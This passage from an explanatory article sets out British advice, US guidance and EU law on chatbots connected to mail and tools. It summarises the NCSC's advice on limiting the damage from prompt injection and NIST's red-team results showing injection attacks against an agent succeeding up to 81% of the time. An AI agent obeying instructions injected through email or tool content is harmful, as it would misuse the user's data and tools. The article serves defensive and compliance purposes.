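British and American security agencies mostly give advice on connected chatbots, while EU law imposes duties.

| Source | Status | What it means for a connected chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Advice | Limit what a successful prompt injection can do |
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Voluntary guidance and research | Test agents against new and repeated attacks; control their identity and access |
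| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Binding | Protect personal data, explain its use and report serious breaches |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with duties that depend on the use | Extra duties if the chatbot helps to judge job applicants or employees |

In its article on prompt injection, the NCSC advises developers to assume that the model can be tricked and to design systems in which ordinary software limits the damage. For example, a model should not have access to powerful tools while it is reading an outsider's email. The NCSC also recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs and watching for failed tool calls, which may mean that an attacker is practising. If a company cannot accept the remaining risk, the NCSC suggests that a language model may be wrong for the job. Few of the products in the first table follow the advice about outsiders' email by default, because a chatbot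 that reads and answers mail needs access to both the mail and the tools.

In January 2025, NIST's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported on attacks against an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and a new one designed for that model succeeded 81%. When the testers repeated attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A company should therefore ask a supplier what percentage of attacks succeeded, whether its testers wrote new ones, and how many times they tried each attack.

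In January 2026, NIST asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents, including how to limit their access and detect attacks. In February it published a paper on giving agents their own identities and permissions, which is also a priority for MCP's maintainers. Neither document creates a legal duty, although a customer can contractually require a supplier to follow NIST's guidance.

The GDPR applies whenever a connected chatbot processes personal data, which includes reading an ordinary mailbox. The employer is usually the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the chatbot's maker is usually a "processor", which acts on the employer's instructions. The two need a contract that sets out the processor's duties. The employer must also choose settings that limit the use of personal data to what each purpose requires. For example, an employer would struggle to justify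 connecting every employee's mailbox when only the sales team needs to search email.

Both parties must take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the "state of the art" and the cost. The NCSC's advice is not binding, but it can matter under this duty because a regulator could ask why a company ignored a well-known, inexpensive safeguard. Breaching the duty can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

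A controller generally has to tell the regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A processor has to tell the controller "without undue delay". Asana took 12 days to notify customers of the fault in its MCP server, and a European customer whose personal data was involved could reasonably have questioned the delay.

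The EU AI Act regulates a chatbot according to its use. Drafting emails or searching a sales drive is generally not high-risk, but using the same chatbot to rank job applicants or evaluate employees' performance can be. The provider of a high-risk system must make it resistant to manipulation, and the employer must assign trained people to oversee it and tell employees before using it on them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them for employment uses until 2 December 2027.

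The employer will also have to keep the high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. A manager at Marta's firm might ask ChatGPT to assess the sales team from its emails and meeting notes without realising that this could trigger the rule. If the firm relied on OpenAI's log without downloading it, the events would disappear after 30 days.
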